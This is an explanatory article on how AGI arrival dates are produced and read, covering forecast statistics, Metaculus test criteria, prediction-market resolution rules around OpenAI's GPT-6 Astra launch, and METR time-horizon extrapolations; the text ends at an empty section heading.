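# When will AGI arrive? How community forecasts, prediction markets and expert panels arrive at their dates

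## How a forecast of an arrival date is stated and read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. Forecasting websites, betting markets, surveys of researchers and small specialist teams publish estimates, usually as a year.

Forecasts published in 2026 gave very different years for the arrival of AGI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. In February, members of one forecasting site had put even odds on AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The forecast from experts surveyed in April and May was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts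 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A headline could present any of the three as "what forecasters think". They differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI, partly because the questions define AGI differently, and partly because the years are different kinds of number.

Forecast producers differ in who answers and how. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its members' probabilities into a single forecast. On Manifold, users trade mostly in play money, often on questions they wrote themselves. Kalshi is a US exchange where people bet dollars on whether an event will happen, and Polymarket is a similar real-money market that runs on cryptocurrency. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 date, surveys the same group of people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel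 of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. A separate series of surveys, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, asks people who publish AI research. Small forecasting teams, such as the AI Futures Project, which produced the 2027 date, build models of AI progress and then publish the judgment of a few people.

### A share of the chance for every year

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can assign a probability to each possible date, such as 2027 or 2028, and to "never", so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This is called a probability distribution, and it can be used for any uncertain quantity. In 2026, for example, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* priced the AI company's stock-market value in bands. At one point they gave about a 2% chance to a value under $1.25 trillion, 6% to $1.25–1.50 trillion, 66% to $1.50–1.75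 trillion and most of the remainder to the two bands above.

Adding up the shares from the lowest value gives the cumulative probability. In the Polymarket case, the chance of a value under $1.75 trillion was about 74%. For an arrival date, the cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of a given year. It can only rise or stay level over time, and it stays below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI may never come.

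Most published AGI dates are points on that rising curve. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%. The interquartile range runs from the date where it crosses 25% to the date where it crosses 75%, so the forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives within that range. In Metaculus's February 2026 forecast, the curve crossed 25% in 2029 and 50% in 2033.

Two invented forecasts, both made at the end of 2026 and both with a median of 2031, show how much the median leaves out.

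| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 14% |
| 2028 | 3% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 25% | 43% |
| 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| 2032 | 75% | 55% |
| 2035 | 97% | 62% |
| 2045 | over 99% | 75% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 90% |

Forecast A would suit someone who thinks the remaining work is well understood and will take about five years. Forecast B would suit someone who thinks present methods may succeed very soon but that, if they fail, the missing ideas could take decades. A ministry deciding whether it needs a plan by the end of 2028 faces a 3% chance of AGI arriving by then under A and a 25% chance under B. The two forecasts have the same median, so the difference shows only when their interquartile ranges are also given, 2030 to 2032 for A and 2028 to 2045 for B.

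A forecaster with a median of 2031 sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive later or never, so 2031 is not a date by which they are confident of seeing it. Under A, nearly all of that 50% falls before the end of 2035. Under B, half of it falls after 2045, and 10% of the total probability is on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. If 2031 ends without AGI and the forecasters have learned nothing else, the median moves to 2032 under A and to 2045 under B. A forecaster's median can therefore move by many years because the early dates have passed, with no change in the underlying view.

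Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and warned that the interquartile (25–75%) ranges they reported reflect respondents' uncertainty about the future. Such a range is easy to mistake for a margin of error, which measures how precisely a survey captures what researchers think and shrinks as more people answer. The margin of error shrank between their 2022 and 2023 surveys because the sample was larger, but the respondents' predictions had not converged.

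### Median, mean and most likely year

The mean date is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its chance. When a distribution has a long right tail, meaning that some of the chance stretches far into the future, the mean can be much later than the median, as in Forecast B. If we leave out the 10% for "after 2100 or never" and spread the chance in each remaining row of the table evenly across its years, the mean is about 2038, while the median is still 2031. If we count that 10% as arrival in 2200, the mean moves to the mid-2050s and the median stays in 2031. If the 10% stands for "never", there is no mean. This is why forecasters mostly quote medians for arrival dates. Even careful writers sometimes mix up the terms. 80,000 Hours calls the Metaculus estimate a mean in a chart caption and a median in the text of the same page.

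A third candidate is the mode, the single most likely year. Under forecast B it is 2027, which has a 14% probability, higher than any later year. So a person can believe both that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably arrive after 2027.

This happened with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the scenario was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving faster.

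Newspapers read *AI 2027* as a prediction for a specific date. When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the scenario's modal year, 2027, with a different kind of figure, as the project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The new figure in most of the articles was the model's output with every input set to its median value, which can differ substantially from the median of many simulated runs. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measured from 2027, the delay looks a year longer. The team conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

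A year can also come from another point on the curve. Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the same forecast can be quoted as "2027" or "2047". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, while the date given with 90% confidence was 2040. "Best guess" is ambiguous, since some people will answer with a median and others with a most likely year.

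Some forecasts give a year without a probability curve. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review, with the prediction "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on how that prediction could be graded, points out that it was the only one of the report's nine predictions without a definition. It also lacks a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with the other forecasts, even those that give the same year.

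### Forecasts that assume something else

An unconditional forecast gives the chance that AGI arrives by some date, whatever else happens, while a conditional forecast gives that chance assuming something else is true. A conditional forecast quoted without its assumption can look identical to an unconditional one.

The 2050 date is conditional. LEAP's organisers first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. They then asked for the year, supposing that this does happen, and the answers had a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To remove the supposition, multiply:

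chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if before 2100

That makes 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance passes 50% between the last two dates, around 2057 if it rises evenly. This calculation is rough, because the 80% and the years are medians from separate answers and may not all match any one panelist's view. Still, the experts' figures imply that AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, which is hard to tell from the Forecasting Research Institute's heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

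The 2027 date depends on a different kind of condition. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in AI development, but they gave no probability for this in their headline forecast, so readers have to supply their own. Someone who accepted a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that year out, would put the overall chance of arrival in 2027 at 45%. The condition matters more than usual here because the same post calls for an industry-wide pause, and the forecast would no longer apply if its readers brought one about.

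Survey questions also come with conditions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking when machines would be able to do every task. A companion question, about when every occupation could be automated, did not include that instruction. Its 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for the first question. The researchers could not explain a gap of almost seventy years between such similar events, but they listed the missing assumption, the order of the questions and differences in how people understood them as possible causes.

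Forecasters can also condition on evidence. The AI Futures Project's model produces many simulated futures, and for the November update the team kept only those that matched a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Among these, the median date for AI that could replace the best researchers was February 2027. When the team also required a match with a lower figure for May 2026, the dates moved later, because that figure meant the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the futures kept earlier.

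### Why the published figure is usually a combination

Kokotajlo's medians and Benaich's prediction are each one person's view, but most of the published dates above combine several people's answers or are the middle answer of a group. One way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities for each date. Averaging forecasts A and B gives a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, halfway between 3% and 25%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves in this way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the combining require judgment.

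Combining forecasts can make them more accurate because individual errors can cancel. Suppose AGI arrives in 2036, and three people had predicted 2028, 2032 and 2045. They missed by eight, four and nine years, but their average, 2035, missed by only one because two were too early and one was too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites research in which the combined forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts, at least on well-specified questions.

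Cancelling needs errors that are at least partly independent. Now suppose the three had said 2028, 2030 and 2035 and AGI came in 2042. The average, 2031, misses by eleven years, exactly as much as the three people did on average, since all of them were too early. There is a standard formula for the cases in between. If each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of σ years, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the typical error of their average is

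σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If each forecaster is typically off by ten years and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of a hundred forecasts is typically off by one year. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to about 6.1 years, and averaging ten thousand reduces it only to about 5.5. Beyond a small group, finding people who would be wrong for different reasons helps more than finding more people.

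AI forecasters read the same results and often each other's forecasts, so they can make the same mistakes. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus members are unusually interested in AI, which might pull their dates earlier. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) had all expected too little. Averaging those groups' forecasts would not have corrected the error.

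The November forecast of 2027 has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its authors all agreed on the year, but the largest influence on them was one report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, their forecasts are probably all too early.

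## What each question counts as AGI

The main forecasts of AGI use three kinds of target. Metaculus lists tests and counts AGI as arriving on the day a single system can pass all of them. Contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out if a company announces that it has built AGI. Most surveys of researchers are about machines that can replace human work, which is also how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. Manifold's markets sometimes mix all three.

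AI could reach any one of these targets without reaching the others. A company can announce AGI long before its system can assemble a model car, and an AI that did most office work might never take the tests on Metaculus's list.

### Metaculus's two lists of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Each lists four conditions, all of which a single software system must meet. A member called Anthony (2020) posted the easier list in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Barnett (2020) posted the harder one seven months later in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

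| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Solve Winograd schemas; reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | Average at least 90% on MMLU |
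| Programming | None | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In an adversarial one, they ask whatever they think is most likely to expose a machine. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this sort for chatbots. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and readers use common sense to tell which one it means. The SAT is a US university admissions test, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems.

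In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, judged that AI had met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). By his count, GPT-3 had met the Winograd schema condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition, which left only the Atari game.

That count is generous in two ways. The question requires a single system that does everything, but Mollick credited three generations of models with one success each, though a newer model can presumably repeat what the older ones did. The rules also require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Data drawn from much of the public web very likely includes more than that, and outsiders would struggle to check.

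*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only adversarial one. If Mollick is right, AI passed it before it finished a 1984 Atari game. AI may soon beat the game too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games, using the test-maker's own harness (the software around a model that supplies memory and tools). With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9%, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by analysts at the research firm Forrester. Somebody would still have to run the Atari test itself, within the limit on hours of play, and publish the result.

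AI has met the exam condition on the harder list and probably the programming one. GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and later models passed 90%. The exam condition has also become easier to meet. An earlier wording, preserved in Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject. A March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, includes only the average score requirement, so an AI with one very weak subject could now pass.

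Few companies still report results on APPS, since developers have moved on to newer benchmarks. One published attempt with GPT-4 solved 22% of the problems. Today's models are far better programmers, but the condition could stay formally unmet because nobody runs the test. If enough of the APPS problems contain mistakes, even a perfect programmer would score below the required 90%.

The model car looks like the main obstacle. The AI has to direct a robot to assemble a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could follow. One demonstration is enough. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said Astra could create an animated car transmission in design software, lay out a circuit board and fill out a draft tax return (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). All of this was work on a screen rather than physical assembly.

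A question that requires every condition can resolve only when AI meets the last of them. A forecaster who gives the car condition a 30% chance by 2030, and each of the other three 95%, cannot give general AI more than a 30% chance by then. The community estimate was September 2032 when Longterm Wiki copied the page. That date partly reflects the members' view of robotics, so the question could stay open for years after an AI can do all purely intellectual work.

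The two-hour Turing test may also delay the question's resolution. Judges are trying to identify the machine, so a system has to hide any ability that people lack, such as writing a flawless essay in seconds. AI companies have little commercial reason to train a model to do that.

Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Under the text that Manifold reproduces, the question as a whole can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first:

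- a direct demonstration of one system meeting every condition
- a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet them
- a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough to report its progress and name objects while it builds the car. This is meant to rule out a system that merely combines four specialised programs.

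A developer's own claim is enough in principle, but the developer must claim that the system meets these four conditions, not just that it is AGI. The question resolves to the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, which may be well before anyone agrees that it qualified.

### Manifold's home-made rules

The person who writes a Manifold market usually also judges its outcome. *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, a market with only ten traders, requires one publicly demonstrated system that performs at expert level in at least five fields, picks up new tasks from few or no examples without retraining, and carries out projects lasting several days that produce measurable value. The system must also either be widely recognized as AGI by credible researchers or major labs, or meet OpenAI's charter definition.

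Current systems arguably meet much of this definition. Fried reported that Astra had set records on biology, chemistry, medical and physics evaluations and had helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. On ARC-AGI-3, it wrote its own software tools while playing games that were new to it, although Forrester noted that it keeps nothing it learned after a run ends. Recognition is the condition that most clearly remains unmet. The question doesn't require a robot, which is one reason to expect earlier dates here than on Metaculus's general AI question.

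The market's creator decides the outcome, and has promised not to accept a company's claim about its own product without outside verification. If the answer is "genuinely ambiguous" at the deadline, the market is void and traders get their money back. Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance of a clear yes, a 40% chance of a clear no and a 20% chance of a refund. They neither gain nor lose from a refund, so they should price a yes at 40 out of 80, or 50%. The price is therefore a forecast of the chance of a yes if the creator can reach a verdict, which is higher than the overall chance of a yes.

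Another user opened a separate market for each coming year and defined AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. The definition includes no list of tests, so traders have to guess how that user will apply it.

### Replacing human work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The survey by Grace and colleagues sets a higher bar by requiring every task instead of most. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date concerns only AI research. LEAP relies on its panel's agreement instead of such a definition.

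This target is close to what many people want to know, which is how AI affects the economy, but it is hard to measure. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans it refers to and what the systems are smarter at.

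Some people have defined AGI by a sum of money. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). This definition is easier to check, but an AI could meet it with a single lucky product while most jobs stayed the same.

Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, judges in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that current AI does not meet the charter's definition on the public evidence. No one is responsible for deciding whether an AI meets that definition. A prediction market needs someone to decide because, unlike a survey, it pays people for being right.

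### Contracts on an announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket settle their AGI bets on a statement rather than a measure of intelligence. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI", according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare. Traders can bet on an announcement before 2027, 2028 or 2030.

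Polymarket's contract pays if "OpenAI or an official representative" announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. It resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket, a site that grades market rules for clarity, gave these rules a C on its page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, partly because they name several sources without explaining which takes precedence if they conflict.

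Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes an outcome and backs it with a deposit. If nobody objects in time, the proposal stands. After repeated objections, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome.

Both contracts require only that OpenAI announce AGI, so an announcement about its current systems would be enough. Both would also resolve "no" if Anthropic or Google built AGI and OpenAI announced nothing. In 2025, traders on the two exchanges put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI that year at about one in four, while Manifold's traders put the chance of AGI itself at 14%. These were different groups, but the gap is in the expected direction, since announcing AGI is easier than building it. Metaculus has had a similar question about whether any major lab would claim AGI in 2025, and Barnett's page showed it at 1% that October.

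Traders on these exchanges pay close attention to wording. Kalshi had one contract on OpenAI releasing Astra before 1 October and another on it releasing "a model called GPT-6 or greater" by the same deadline. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reported that on 2 September the first traded at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar and the second at 87 to 89. Traders therefore saw about a 10% chance that OpenAI would release the same model under another name. OpenAI released it the next day as GPT-6 Astra.

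### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 was an unusually good test of the announcement rules, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came very close to making the kind of announcement they describe.

Shortly before the launch, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, and saw no significance in declaring it. He also described it as "sort of" here, or close, according to Information Age. On an earlier podcast, he had proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*. That remark included the words "okay, fine, we built AGIs", which, taken out of context, meet Polymarket's rule better than anything Brockman said.

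At the press briefing, Brockman said that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left others to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

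A trader holding "yes" on Polymarket could argue that a company's president is an official representative, that Brockman told reporters Astra was AGI, and that news outlets around the world reported it that way. A trader holding "no" could reply that Brockman gave a personal opinion and passed up a direct invitation to make it official. Bauschard took the second view the next morning, reading the remark as a claim about history rather than a report that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI.

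The "no" reading seems to fit the literal wording better, because both rules require OpenAI to announce something it has done. The case for "no" is stronger on Kalshi, where the outcome depends on OpenAI alone. Headlines could have more influence on Polymarket's outcome because its rules include a clause on credible reporting.

The last well-documented prices are from before the briefing, so they cannot show how traders reacted to Brockman. Kalshi's contract for an announcement before 2027 stood at 15% in April, and Polymarket's stood at 12% on 3 June. The accounts by Fried, Siegler and Information Age mention no payout or dispute on either exchange.

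Share prices are a poor guide to whether AGI has arrived. On 6 September Huang posted that it had. He does not represent OpenAI, so the post could not trigger either contract. When US markets reopened on 8 September, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15% and Nvidia fell 2%, Roytburg reported. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained, and said Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. Investors could agree with him about OpenAI's lead and still doubt that Astra was AGI.

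### The end of the Microsoft clause

Brockman's "contractual trigger" referred to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its major backer. For years, that agreement meant Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies had reportedly agreed to count a system as AGI if it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They later announced that an expert panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not defined the term, set out any criteria or named the panel's members.

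The clause ended on 27 April 2026, according to *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026).

While the clause stood, declaring AGI could have changed OpenAI's rights against Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it and Microsoft had a reason to contest the declaration. Executives also had to be careful about using the term. Without the clause, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without legal consequences, and the company gained little from a formal statement. This probably makes loose remarks more common and makes OpenAI less likely to issue the clear announcement that the prediction markets require. Older prices on an OpenAI announcement also partly reflected expectations about a contract dispute, so we should be cautious about comparing them with prices after April.

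OpenAI still has some reasons to declare that it has reached AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made a bold claim more valuable but also meant investors could later hold the company to it.

### Passing the tests without general ability

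Metaculus's lists have a less obvious weakness as measures of AGI than the announcement contracts do. The tests on them were reasonable signs of general ability, but each becomes a weaker sign once a developer trains a model to pass it. For example, a developer could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT maths, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would count as "unified" under the rules because it would be one network that could describe what it was doing, but it might be worse than before at everything else.

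The harder list is more difficult to game, since few narrow systems could pass a two-hour test by hostile judges. Even so, a Manifold market about it, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% in April 2026. Its creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new capabilities for itself might still pass. Only seven people had traded, in play money, so the figure shows little more than that the worry exists.

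Astra's game scores raised the same doubt with a real system. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim it was AGI. Johnson argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

The usual reply is that looser questions cannot be settled. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used Metaculus's easier list of criteria and also required "industry experts" to agree. One trader wanted to bet but rejected that rule because they considered industry experts biased. Another bet "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements, which a person can check.

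The reaction to Astra suggests that the trader who refused was right to worry. Forrester had published its own definition in August 2025 and concluded that Astra met the first of its four stages, "competent AGI". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, accused Huang of offering no evidence and no definitions. Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have a list of ten requirements, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester complained that several of these look more like superintelligence. The outcome of a market that left the matter to "experts" would therefore have depended on which experts were consulted.

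The lists are flawed definitions of AGI, but readers can at least see the flaws. A reader who thinks AGI doesn't require robotics can see that Metaculus's list includes assembling a model car, and treat its date as too late. It is much harder to adjust the date from a market whose creator will decide whether AGI has arrived, because readers don't know how the creator will judge it.

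## The evidence that forecasters turn into dates

Most people who enter a date on a forecasting site or in a survey explain little about how they reached it. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, the inputs each forecaster chose and every revision, so its forecasts are the easiest to trace from the evidence to the predicted date. Its forecasters start with a measured trend in AI ability and decide what level would mean that AI had automated a kind of work. They then extend the trend to that level, allowing for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

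*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts several milestones. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would give up all its human programmers before it gave up AI coding tools. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental work. The team uses "AGI" to mean this last milestone when it charts its forecasts.

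### METR's time horizon

The original version of the model relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is calculated. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so an AI model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

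The 50% horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

The latest readings are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

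### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

months to the milestone = log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour, so this calculation starts from one hour in February 2026. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about eleven times. At four months per doubling, that takes 44 months, until October 2029. The table shows how the date changes if doubling is slower or the requirement is three working years.

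| Time per doubling | One year required | Three years required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| 5.5 months | February 2031 | November 2031 |

Tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Slowing the doubling time from 4 to 5.5 months delays the date by well over a year because the extra 1.5 months applies to each of the eleven doublings. METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling would mean the one-year requirement is met in mid-2032. The starting point also matters, because the two ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.6 doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the faster rate.

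Forecasters therefore disagree about which period of past data to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four capability measures it examined, including METR's time horizon. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seems to explain the acceleration. The shorter doubling time is right if the faster pace lasts, but too short if reasoning models brought only a one-off gain.

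Daniel Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, earlier than every date in the table, mainly because the AI Futures Model allows growth to speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the October 2029 date would become mid-2028. One argument for expecting this speed-up is that someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. But METR found in March 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

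### Programmers' speed-up and company revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August the team added two other trends.

The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the extrapolation uses the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

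The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April, but there is good reason to distrust self-reports. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027.

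The second new trend is revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The project extends that relationship and guesses what a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

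All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift inputs. They acknowledged that they might have unknowingly chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

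### From faster programmers to faster AI progress

A company whose programmers work twice as fast does not make AI progress twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, illustrated the difference with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives a total output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level.

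Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrowed a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

Kwa thought 2.8 was probably a little high, because AI may write more lines for the same result and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate for researchers was about 2.5, though AI help with anything besides coding would raise it.

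This last step can shorten a forecast a lot. If progress runs at 1.8 times its old pace, work that would have taken 18 months takes ten, and the resulting better models may raise the pace again. The AI Futures Model simulates this loop. An August revision slowed the simulated loop somewhat, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements.

### The revisions of April and August

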